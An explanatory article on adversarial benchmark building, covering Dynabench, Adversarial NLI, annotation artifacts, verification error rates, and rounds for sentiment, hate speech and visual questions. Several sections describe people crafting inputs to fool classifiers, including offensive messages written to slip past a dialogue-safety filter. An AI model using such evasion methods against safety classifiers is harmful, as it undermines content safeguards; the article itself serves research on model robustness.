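# Dynabench-style adversarial dataset creation, and whether machine-generated rounds can replace human annotators

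## Why language benchmarks wear out, and the idea of writing questions against a model

Adversarial dataset creation, or adversarial collection, is a way of building test and training data for AI models in which a person writes questions while a working model answers them. The researchers keep the questions the model gets wrong, provided other people agree the questions are sound, then train a better model and begin again. The model the writer tries to fool is called the target model, and each cycle is called a round. Facebook AI Research opened a public platform for this work, Dynabench, in September 2020. In their paper *Dynabench*, its founders, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), mainly complained that models reached human-level scores on ordinary tests of language ability within a few years or less, and that flaws in the data made the tests easier than they looked.

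### How researchers build a fixed test

A benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. It usually has a training set for the model to learn from, a development set for tuning, and a test set for the final score. Training sets often contain hundreds of thousands of examples, more than a research group can write, so many groups use crowdsourcing. They split the work into small tasks and pay strangers on a site such as Amazon Mechanical Turk to do them.

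Much of the work on adversarial collection concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a text (the premise) entails a statement (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". That pair comes from the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). Workers saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and were asked to write three new captions: one definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). About 2,500 workers produced some 570,000 pairs. For a tenth of the pairs, including all 10,000 in the test set, four more workers each chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes,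 counting the writer's, became the official one. The official label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of these pairs, and in another 2% no label had three votes. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, which applies largely the same method to a wider range of texts.

The other task that recurs in this work is extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question about a passage by marking the words that contain the answer. Given a paragraph on the weather and the question "What causes precipitation to fall?", the answer is "gravity". Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) collected 107,785 such questions on 536 Wikipedia articles for *SQuAD*. They paid workers $9 an hour to spend about four minutes on each paragraph, writing up to five questions and highlighting the answers, and disabled copying and pasting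 so that workers would use their own words. For the development and test sets, at least two more workers answered each question afresh. People scored 86.8% on a measure of word overlap with the recorded answers, and the researchers' own model scored 51.0%. Within about four months, another group's model reached 70.3%.

### A year at the top

GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, wore out even faster. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine existing English tasks, including MultiNLI, into one test with one average score. Researchers run their models on the test questions and upload the answers to a website for scoring. The correct labels for some tasks have never been public. The team's best model scored 70.0, and they wrote that solving GLUE was "beyond the capabilities of current models and methods".

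Later models learned from huge amounts of raw text before being trained on labelled examples. Google's BERT, one of these models, scored 80.5. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reported a top model score of 83.9 as of 24 May 2019 and measured the human score at 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that the best model had reached 88.4 by early July. When the best models score this close to the top of the scale, researchers say that the benchmark has saturated.

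The human score in that comparison is modest. Nangia and Bowman gave crowdworkers 20 practice examples per task and took the majority vote of five. On one task, spotting duplicate Quora questions, BERT beat the workers by more than 12 points. BERT had trained on 364,000 examples, and the researchers found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels in the data, so part of its lead probably came from learning patterns specific to how that dataset was labelled. On the items where all five workers agreed, people averaged 93.7 and BERT 83.5. GLUE also came with a small diagnostic set that experts wrote by hand to test points such as double negation. Models scored 0.42 there on a correlation scale where people had scored 0.80, even as they passed people on the overall GLUE score. GLUE had stopped being a useful measure of progress well before models had the abilities it was supposed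 to test.

SuperGLUE, the replacement, appeared in May 2019 with eight tasks, most of them new and all chosen to be hard for the models of the day. A model passed the human score in less than two years. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa at 90.3 and humans at 89.8. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the post that launched the platform, reports that models took about 18 years to match people on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, about six to pass them on the photographs of ImageNet, and about one on GLUE. Each replacement takes researchers months of work, which is a lot for a benchmark that lasts only a year.

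### Right answers for the wrong reasons

High scores would matter less if they came from something other than the skill under test, and in NLI some of them did. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave the name annotation artifacts to patterns that the way of collecting data leaves behind, and that let a model guess the label without doing the task. One of their examples has a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The three hypotheses are:

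- "There are at least three people on a loading dock." (entailment)
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." (neutral)
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." (contradiction)

A reader who covers up the premise can still make a good guess at the label. The word "not" suggests contradiction, a made-up motive suggests neutral, and a vague "at least" suggests entailment.

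To measure how well such guessing works, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common of the three labels gives 34.3%, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MultiNLI test sets. The likely cause is that workers who must write three sentences quickly fall back on habits, some of which seem to come from the instructions. The SNLI instructions used a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" as the sample neutral sentence. In the finished data, "animal" and "outdoors" were among the strongest signs of entailment, and purpose clauses were a sign of neutral. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

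Full NLI models, which see the premise, appear to rely on the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on the former and 72.7% on the latter. The items a simple classifier misses may also be harder or more ambiguous, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 20-point gap. Deleting the easy items doesn't solve the problem, because if a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels.

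Any regular way of writing leaves traces that can give away the label, whether the text comes from people, templates or large language models. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten NLI datasets, grouped by what people had done to create them. Where people wrote the hypotheses, the model was much more accurate than always guessing the most common label (69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI). Where software or rules produced the sentence pairs and people only judged them, the gain was zero on three of five datasets and under seven points on the other two. But the model also scored 86.6% against 65.4% on a dataset that researchers had generated from templates with very little human work. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the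 same weakness in NLI data written by language models, and classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses worked better on another's than on SNLI. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top cues for contradiction in SNLI are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

### Paying people to find the errors

A person who can see a model's answers can look for questions where its shortcuts fail. Meta AI gives the example of a benchmark of questions about pictures, where the answer to "how many" is so often "2" that a model can do well on those questions by always giving that answer. A question writer who notices this can expose the shortcut by asking about a picture that shows three of something.

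The idea is older than GLUE. In 2011, *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, turned it into a paid game. The classifier being tested screened web pages for hate speech on behalf of advertisers. Fewer than one page in a thousand contains hate speech, so random checks find almost no misses, and checking the pages where the classifier is least confident overlooks those where it is confident and wrong. The researchers paid workers to submit pages that it would misclassify. In the first version, workers waited minutes or hours to hear whether they had succeeded, which spoiled the game, so the team changed it to show the classifier's output instantly. They also made the bonus, at most 50 cents, increase with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. Separate, trusted judges decided whether the answer really was wrong, because some players submitted random pages and insisted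 that the classifier had made a mistake.

Of the hate-speech pages players submitted, 27% were real errors, compared with 9% when people inspected a sample spread across the classifier's confidence range. For adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. The comparison somewhat overstates the game's advantage, because players saw the classifier's decision before choosing what to submit. More tellingly, the classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors.

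Those workers searched for existing pages, whereas participants in Build It Break It, a 2017 contest, wrote the test items themselves. *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes how "builders" entered programs that label film reviews as positive or negative, while "breakers" slightly changed real review sentences. One sample pair is "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!" Both are positive, but a crude program might take "mad" as a complaint. A pair broke a program if the program got one sentence right and the other wrong, which helps to identify the cause of the failure. Each breaker team's score was the share of its pairs that broke a program, multiplied by that program's accuracy on ordinary reviews and averaged over all programs, so breaking an accurate program counted for more. The contest had only one round, and breakers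 saw the programs' output on sample data but could not test their own sentences. They also supplied their own labels, some of which the organizers found questionable, and the organizers recommended an outside check in future.

Two of the four breaker teams in the film-review task already used machines to write. The other two used linguistic strategies and scored 31.17 and 28.66. A team from Melbourne that generated its changes by reinforcement learning scored 19.28, and a company in Vilnius that used a neural text generator scored 7.48. People checked grammar and labels for the Melbourne team, and the Vilnius team picked its 100 sentences by hand, so neither method was fully automatic. Both teams used 2017 technology, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current language model could do.

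Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, added retraining and repeated rounds. Crowdworkers tried to write offensive messages that a classifier would pass as safe, with two tries for each of five points. The researchers trained a new classifier on the 1,000 messages from that round, then asked workers to beat both it and the original. Average scores fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 and then 1.6. Having a classifier to beat also changed what workers wrote. Profanity appeared in 18.2% of messages when workers were simply asked to be offensive, but in only 2.6% in the first round and 1.2% by the third, while the word "not" became more common. When workers could instead reply to a snippet of conversation, their average rose again to 2.89, because a harmless sentence can be cruel in context. The earlier fall in scores had therefore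 measured resistance only to standalone messages.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) then combined live feedback, independent checking and retraining in one procedure for natural language inference, which Dynabench built on.

### Three jobs

In these projects, people write questions, supply answers, and verify that both are sound. The projects divide these three tasks differently.

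| Project | Who writes | Who supplies the answer | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Bowman and colleagues) | Crowdworker | The task sets the label before the worker writes | Four other workers, for a tenth of the pairs |
| SQuAD (Rajpurkar and colleagues) | Crowdworker | The same worker, by highlighting | At least two others, for development and test questions |
| Beat the Machine (Attenberg and colleagues) | Worker finds an existing page | The task sets the type of page to find | Trusted judges |
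| Build It Break It (Ettinger and colleagues) | Breaker team, by hand or by program | The same team | Optional crowd labels for comparison |
| Dialogue safety (Dinan and colleagues) | Crowdworker | The task sets the label "offensive" | No separate step for the offensive messages |

Verification matters much more in adversarial collection than in ordinary collection. Suppose that writers mislabel 6.8% of NLI pairs, the share of SNLI pairs in which the vote went against the writer, and that the target model is right 90% of the time, whether or not the writer is. In an ordinary dataset, 6.8% of the labels are then wrong. If the researchers keep only the pairs on which model and writer disagree, then out of every 100 pairs written they keep about nine real model errors and six writer errors, so roughly 40% of what they keep is mislabeled. This share grows as the model improves, because more of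 its apparent errors are actually the writer's, and it reaches nearly 80% with a model that is right 98% of the time.

Writing the question, supplying the answer, and verifying both are separate jobs, and a machine could take over any one of them without the others. In 2017, the Melbourne team had machines do most of the writing and kept people to check the labels. Whether machine-generated rounds can replace human annotators therefore depends on which of these jobs a machine can now do well enough.

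## One round of adversarial collection, step by step

Nie and colleagues built the dataset Adversarial NLI by running three rounds of a procedure they called HAMLET (Human-And-Model-in-the-Loop Enabled Training) on Mechanical Turk. In the first round, writers worked against a BERT model that the team had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. In the second and third, they worked against RoBERTa, a stronger Facebook model with the same basic design. One item from the second round, about melee weapons, went through every stage of the process, including a disagreement between the people who checked it.

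### From context to confirmed error

The writer received a target label and a Wikipedia passage as context. The passage defines a melee weapon as one for direct hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The label was contradiction, so the instructions asked for a hypothesis that was "definitely incorrect" given the text. The writer entered "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat."

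The target model classified the pair, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each label. After a failed attempt, the writer can use these probabilities to see how close the model came to a mistake, which helps with the next attempt. This attempt succeeded because the model chose entailment. The writer then had to suggest why the model had gone wrong, and answered that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged". If the model had been right, the writer would have tried again with the same context and label, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.

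Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder. They also paid a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and that other people then confirmed. The confirmation matters because the easiest way to make a model appear wrong is to write a hypothesis that doesn't fit the label, much as some players of Beat the Machine submitted random pages.

Verifiers then checked the melee pair. The first labeled it a contradiction, as the writer had, but the second labeled it neutral, perhaps because the passage never says what the weapons are good for. A third verifier agreed with the writer, so the item counted as a confirmed error. The team needed a third verifier only when the first two did not both agree with the writer. If two verifiers agreed on a different label, they overruled the writer, and if no verifiers agreed, the team discarded the item.

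Only confirmed errors could enter the development and test sets, and the melee item went into the development set. The team balanced the three labels, so guessing scores about 33%. They also reserved some writers for the test set and kept all of those writers' work out of the training data. A model that had only learned the habits of the training-set writers should do worse on the reserved writers' items. Models trained on all three rounds did score three to five points lower on those items, a difference Nie and colleagues call negligible.

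The training set also includes the overruled items and all the unchecked hypotheses that the model classified correctly. The published rates imply that only about 10,000 of its 163,000 examples (6%) are confirmed model errors, and that most are failed attempts to fool the model.

Finally, the team trained a new target model on everything collected so far and started the next round with new contexts. From the second round on, they trained several versions of RoBERTa with different random seeds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model.

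### Three rounds

A round's fooling rate is the share of attempts on which the model's answer differs from the writer's. The validated model error rate is the share of all collected examples on which verifiers confirmed that the model was wrong.

| Round | Target model | Fooling rate | Validated error rate | Tries, mean (median) | Seconds per confirmed error, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
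| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 (2) | 199 (125) |
| 2 | RoBERTa copies, also trained on round 1 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 (4) | 355 (189) |
| 3 | RoBERTa copies, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 (4) | 284 (157) |
| 3, Wikipedia only | The same | 14.79% | 6.92% | 7.4 (5) | 337 (190) |

Between the first two rounds, the validated rate fell by more than half, and the time a writer needed for each confirmed error rose from just over three minutes to nearly six. Besides training on the first round's data, the team made three other changes that could have contributed: it replaced BERT with a better model, added FEVER (a fact-checking dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia) to the training data, and doubled the number of tries.

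The rate rose slightly in round 3, even though the model had been trained on more adversarial data than in earlier rounds. Rounds 1 and 2 drew all their contexts from Wikipedia, but round 3 added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. In one news item, a goose ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." Both verifiers agreed that the text entails this, but the model predicted neutral.

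On the Wikipedia part of round 3, the validated error rate fell further, to 6.92%, and writers needed more tries. The rate on the other texts works out to about 9%. Nie and colleagues point out that an error rate therefore measures a model only if the writers and the difficulty of the contexts stay the same. Kiela and colleagues add that rates are not necessarily comparable between tasks, because the interfaces and target models differ.

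These steps made the data expensive. Kiela and colleagues estimated that writing and checking an example cost about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. They expected later rounds to cost more as models became harder to fool.

### What training on earlier rounds did

Nie and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on each round's test set, first with ordinary training data (SNLI and MultiNLI for BERT, those plus FEVER for RoBERTa) and then with each round's data added.

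| Model and training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary data (round 1 target) | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
| BERT, plus round 1 | 44.2 | 32.6 | 29.3 |
| BERT, plus rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 33.4 |
| BERT, plus all three rounds | 57.2 | 49.0 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary data | 54.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus round 1 (round 2 target) | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
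| RoBERTa, plus rounds 1 and 2 (round 3 target) | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa, plus all three rounds | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |

The score in the first row is zero by construction, because the test set contains only items that this model got wrong. The round 2 and 3 targets score about 20% because each target had several copies, and one copy sometimes gets right an item that another got wrong. Their scores are still well below the 33% expected from random guessing, so most of the errors that writers found were common to all the copies.

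Training on a round's data greatly improved scores on that round's test set. RoBERTa rose from 19.3 to 44.3 on round 2 and from 20.4 to 44.4 on round 3. Scores on the next round improved much less. BERT is the fairer test of this because it was not the target after round 1. Adding the first round's data raised its round 2 score by less than four points, and after training on the first two rounds it scored 33.4 on round 3, about the same as guessing.

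Adding all three rounds to the training data left RoBERTa's accuracy on other benchmarks practically unchanged, at 92.6 on SNLI and about 91 on MultiNLI. In a separate experiment, the team replaced part of the ordinary training data with an equal number of adversarial examples. Accuracy on round 1's development set rose from 45.1 to 72.6, and accuracy on SNLI barely changed.

They also compared confirmed errors with unverified examples as training data, again in equal amounts. The confirmed errors were far more useful, and in the later rounds a model trained on the unverified examples did no better than chance. This supports verification, but less strongly than it seems to, because the target model had already got the unverified examples right, so a model probably had less to learn from them.

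Annotation artifacts remained. A RoBERTa model trained and tested on the hypotheses alone scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 on the three rounds, well above chance, though far below its 71.4 on SNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, the model that also read the context did only two or three points better. To test whether poor training data explained this, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on Adversarial NLI alone. It scored about 86 on MultiNLI, roughly what BERT achieves after training on 943,000 ordinary examples, so they concluded that the data were fine and the test items were very hard for the models of 2019. Some of that difficulty comes from selecting items that RoBERTa in particular got wrong, and BERT does slightly better than RoBERTa on round 3.

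### What fooled the models

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, tagged all 3,200 development items by the kinds of reasoning they require. One linguist did nearly all the tagging, over several hundred hours, using 40 tags in a few broad groups. An item could have several tags, but each applied only if a person would need that kind of reasoning to reach the label. For example, a date in the text did not make an item numerical unless the label depended on it.

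| Kind of reasoning | What it includes | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Outside facts, and what is plausible | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numerical | Dates, ages, counting | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic | Negation, comparison, "and" and "or", synonyms, idioms | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Tricky | Word order, implied meaning, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reference | Working out who or what a word refers to | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

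Many items combine several of these. One context describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror film that is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." A reader has to notice that the title covers two films, know that the year is 2019, and subtract each release year from it. The model predicted contradiction, but both verifiers confirmed the entailment. That label has been wrong since 2020 because the films are now older.

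The most striking change in the table is the fall in numerical items, and almost all of it comes from round 3's new genres. In Williams and colleagues' breakdown by genre, numerical reasoning appears in 39.7% of Wikipedia items, but in only 17.2% of news items, 10.5% of how-to items and 3.5% of fiction items, and five-sixths of round 3's development set comes from outside Wikipedia. These percentages imply that about 40% of round 3's Wikipedia items still needed numerical reasoning, the same as in round 1. Williams and colleagues instead suggest that the first target model was easy to fool with numbers, that its successors learned from those examples, and that writers then had less success with numbers. The rise in "basic" items from 31.4% to 41.2% between rounds 1 and 2 is better evidence that writers found different weaknesses in a different model, because both rounds used Wikipedia.

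In the version published in 2022, Williams and colleagues also tested five newer models that had trained on all three rounds. The best of them gave the correct label an average probability of 0.56 on "tricky" items and between 0.61 and 0.64 on the other four kinds. Outside facts, reference, negation and word order stayed difficult even though the data contain plenty of each. The gaps between kinds are small, and the tags are partly a matter of judgment. A second linguist who retagged 300 items agreed with the first 72% of the time on the broad groups, compared with the researchers' estimate of 50% by chance. The results seem strong enough to show that writers relied heavily on outside knowledge and that no single trick explains the errors, but not to support conclusions from a difference of a few points between two kinds of reasoning.

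### Why checking matters more as models improve

Across Adversarial NLI, 18.54% of examples were apparent model errors and 9.52% were confirmed errors, so verifiers upheld about half of the writers' successes. Round 1 had about 18 confirmed errors and 11 unconfirmed ones per 100 examples, and round 2 had about eight and nine. Confirmed errors fell by more than half between the two rounds, while unconfirmed ones fell by only a quarter.

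Some of the unconfirmed items were probably valid, since verifiers also make mistakes, and others had no clear answer. But this pattern is expected when the target model improves and the writers don't.

A formula generalizes the earlier estimate based on SNLI's labels, on the assumption that the model "fails" every question with a wrong answer in the key. If *e* is the share of wrong keys among the candidates and *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound questions, then the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

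*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

If 30 of 1,000 candidate questions (3%) have wrong keys, then after filtering against a model that is 80% accurate, 13% of the remaining questions are miskeyed. At 95% accuracy, the share is 38%, because about 48 real model errors remain alongside the 30 miskeyed questions. At 99%, it is 76%. These figures assume that the model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. That is a little pessimistic, since it sometimes does, but relaxing the assumption lowers the figures without changing the trend.

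Verification reduces *e*, but verifiers have to get better as the model does to hold the final error rate steady. Suppose they catch nine out of ten miskeyed questions and never reject a sound one. With the 95% accurate model, three of the about 51 questions that remain are bad, or 6%. With a 99% accurate model, three of about 13 are bad, or 24%.

The verifiers for Adversarial NLI seem to have been good enough. The linguist who tagged the development sets disagreed with the official label on 3.3% of items in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3. These rates reflect one person's judgment, but they are low for items that had been filtered so severely.

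Agreement between people still doesn't guarantee that a label is right. In one round 3 item, a man named Greg answers a survey, giving all the information he feels comfortable sharing. The hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer labeled this a contradiction and both verifiers agreed, so the model's answer, entailment, was recorded as a confirmed error. Their label is defensible because "some" suggests "not all" in everyday speech, but in logic the model was right, since anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it.

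Ordinary workers can judge a sentence about Greg, but not most of Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of expert-level questions from many fields that also screened its questions against models. Scale AI, one of its makers, says the candidate questions went to models including GPT-4o and o1, 13,000 then went to human experts for review, and 3,000 were in the first public release. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited a later version of 2,500 questions, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected another 1,143.

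The corrections raised the scores of eight leading models by an average of 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items where the question or the answer had been wrong. The gain may partly reflect the team's use of models' answers to help find the faulty items. The filter is also not responsible for all the errors, because the benchmark's answers to hard questions are more likely to be wrong even without filtering. Even so, many of the models' apparent failures were errors in the benchmark. For the remaining 689 questions, Zhai and colleagues could not determine whether the question and its answer were sound.

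## The Dynabench platform and its first four tasks

Dynabench put the procedure behind Adversarial NLI on a public website, where anyone could try to fool a model. Meta AI credited earlier projects with the idea and said the new part was running it at scale, for many tasks, on one platform. The task "owners" were researchers at UNC-Chapel Hill for natural language inference, University College London for question answering, Stanford for sentiment analysis, and the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Sheffield for hate speech detection. Meta AI offered to pay for the annotators.

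### What a visitor could do

In the sentiment task, a visitor picked a label, such as positive, and typed a sentence that fit the label but that the model might misclassify. Meta AI's example is a restaurant review that calls the tacos "to die for" and then complains, "It stinks I won't be able to go back there anytime soon!" The target model ran on a remote server and returned a probability for each label almost immediately. An "inspect model" feature estimated how much each word, such as "stinks," had contributed to the prediction.

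Visitors were then asked to explain on the form why their label was right and why the model had failed or, if it had answered correctly, why it might have failed. Other people checked the examples that fooled the model, and the project team promised to release all the data with names removed. Paid Mechanical Turk workers used the same system through connecting software, while volunteers competed on a public leaderboard.

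Kiela and colleagues chose the adversarial setting because they were less interested in a model's average performance than in its worst-case performance, which is what matters when people rely on the model in a critical system. They expected good examples to become harder to find as models improved, and predicted that expert linguists would become essential.

### Error rates that don't match

In their 2021 paper, Kiela and colleagues gave these totals for the first four tasks:

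| Task | Rounds | Examples | Validated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 4 | 170,294 | 33.24% |
| Question answering | 2 | 36,406 | 33.74% |
| Sentiment analysis | 3 | 19,975 | 35.00% |
| Hate speech detection | 4 | 41,255 | 43.90% |

The NLI task started from the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Its fourth round had just begun, with two target models of different designs so that the examples would depend less on one model's quirks. Question answering used the SQuAD format, and the platform counted the model as fooled if its answer shared too few words with the one the writer had highlighted. The first round of questions came from an earlier project, *Beat the AI*, and the second round targeted a RoBERTa model trained on those questions and SQuAD.

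The NLI error rate in the table is hard to believe. Adversarial NLI accounts for about 169,000 of the 170,294 examples, and its validated error rate was 9.52%. Even if all of the thousand or so new examples were confirmed errors, the overall rate would be only about 10% under the definition Kiela and colleagues give with the table. They don't explain why their figure is higher, and elsewhere in the paper they say the rate in Adversarial NLI's later rounds fell below 10%. Two months later, *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which shares several contributors with Dynabench, still gave 9.52%.

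Two other rows have the same problem. *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020) reports an error rate of 36.6% for the same 41,255 hate-speech entries. *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that writers fooled the model about 19% of the time in a round of exactly 19,975 sentences. The table may divide by something other than all the examples collected, but no source confirms this. Its rate is higher in all three cases, so the figures from the individual datasets are safer to use. Those figures still show many errors, but they give weaker support to the conclusion Kiela and colleagues drew from the table, that language processing was "far from solved".

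### Sentiment: editing a real sentence or writing a new one

Sentiment analysis is the task of judging whether a text is positive, negative or neutral, and some researchers considered it a solved problem. Potts and colleagues tested that view by collecting two rounds of data, only the second of which involved writers. For the first, they searched eight million Yelp reviews for sentences that a RoBERTa model would probably misjudge. Half of their sample came from one-star reviews, in sentences the model classified as positive, or from five-star reviews, in sentences it classified as negative.

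Five crowdworkers then labeled each sentence, since a bad review can contain a positive sentence. For 47% of the sentences, a majority chose positive, negative or neutral and the model had predicted a different label. For example, the model labeled "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" negative, but four of the five workers labeled it positive.

The team trained a second model on these sentences and put it on Dynabench for writers to fool. The writers succeeded only about 19% of the time. Potts and colleagues suggest that the new model was harder to fool, that some writers misunderstood the goal, and that many wrote sentences expressing mixed feelings, which the verifiers could label as mixed but the model could not. One sentence that fooled the model was "Prices are basically like garage sale prices." The model predicted negative, but three of the five verifiers chose positive.

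Before the main collection, the team compared writers who started with an empty box to writers who received a real sentence from a Yelp review and could edit it. Most writers who received a sentence either changed a few words or rewrote nearly everything, and almost none submitted it unchanged or ignored it completely. Their sentences were longer and had a more varied vocabulary than those written from scratch, and were closer on both measures to the real review sentences of the first round.

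Writers who started with an empty box repeated themselves more. Many found that they could fool the model by quoting someone else's opinion and rejecting it, and dozens of examples follow the pattern of "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model could learn to recognize this pattern without getting better at judging sentiment, just as NLI models had learned that "not" suggests contradiction. Potts and colleagues therefore dropped the empty box and kept its sentences out of the development and test sets. Their small pilots compared the style of the sentences but didn't test whether a model learns more from edited ones. Still, the results suggest that giving writers a sentence to edit is a simple way to reduce annotation artifacts.

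Potts and colleagues ran the same five-person checks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, an older standard benchmark of movie-review sentences. Of the roughly 230 development sentences that the benchmark counted as neutral, workers judged only 44 to be neutral and called most of the others positive, negative or mixed. In many older datasets, neutral was the middle of a rating scale, which people also choose when they have mixed feelings or can't decide. Some of the earlier models' apparent weakness on neutral sentences was therefore probably due to faulty labels.

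### Four rounds of hate speech

For hate speech, Vidgen and colleagues hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using crowdworkers. The annotators earned £16 an hour, including for training and meetings, and the work took four months. The first target model was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 existing datasets. The annotators wrote both hateful and harmless entries, and the team trained a new model after each round.

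| Round | What the annotators did | Target model's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented entries freely | 54.7% |
| 2 | Used hints about likely weaknesses; half the entries were small edits that reversed a label | 34.3% |
| 3 | Took inspiration from real hateful posts; half were edits | 27.8% |
| 4 | Did the same, each with an assigned target group | 27.7% |

An edit might replace the group under attack with "the local council", which makes a hateful sentence harmless while leaving most of its words in place. A model that relies on tone alone will misclassify one of the pair. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's predictions, so half the entries after round 1 were not attempts to fool a live model. The fall from 54.7% to 34.3% may therefore partly reflect these edited entries. But the annotators also became more skilled with practice, so Vidgen and colleagues think the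 error rates understate the improvement.

Scores on a fixed set of entries avoid both problems. On round 4's test set, the models targeted in rounds 1 and 2 each scored about 61 out of 100, the round 3 target scored 75, and the round 4 target scored 76. Almost all of the gain came when the team added round 2's data, the first to include hints and edits. A model trained on round 2 alone also scored 75, compared with 52 for one trained on round 1 alone. Vidgen and colleagues did not test hints and edits separately, but together they seem to have helped more than another round of freely invented entries would have.

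They also tested the target models on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short entries in 29 groups, with each group aimed at a specific failing. The first target model got 60% right and the last got 95%. The toxicity classifier Perspective scored 77%, the best of the four systems that HateCheck's creators had tested. It caught 90% of the hateful entries but wrongly flagged more than half of the harmless ones, whereas the last target model was right on 95% of the hateful entries and 93% of the harmless ones.

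HateCheck wasn't fully independent of the training data, because the hints in round 2 covered some of the same weaknesses. Vidgen and colleagues found only 21 entries in their data that matched HateCheck's apart from capitals and punctuation, so copying can't explain the gain. But training on similar examples probably contributed, and they warn that a high score shows only that a model lacks the weaknesses HateCheck tests for.

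Trained annotators found shortcuts too. In round 2, some of them reused the same sentence pattern for one group after another, partly to cover every group and partly to raise their success rate. The team banned such templates. It also found that models did much worse on entries from annotators whose work was not in the training data, and from then on it tested every model on such entries.

Annotators agreed less as the material became more realistic. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their agreement was 0.815 in round 2, 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. In each of the last two rounds, experts reviewed nearly 1,000 entries that other annotators had questioned. Agreement fell partly because the later rounds contained more "animosity", meaning implicit or subtle abuse, which people tend to disagree about. The target models also missed 46% of animosity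 but only 18% of threats. A collection of model errors will therefore contain a large share of the entries whose labels are least certain.

### Questions about pictures

Sheng and colleagues extended the method beyond text with AdVQA, a set of adversarial questions about photographs. On VQA v2, the standard test for this task, the best models they evaluated scored about 74, not far below the human score of 81. For AdVQA, crowdworkers saw a photo and typed questions until the model that won the 2020 VQA competition got one wrong or they had tried at least ten.

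The workers reported the model's errors themselves and did not have to supply the right answer. Two other people then judged whether the model's answer was wrong and whether the picture was necessary and sufficient to answer the question, and a third person settled disagreements. "What is the capital of USA?" would fail that check because nobody needs a picture to answer it. Ten more people answered each question that passed.

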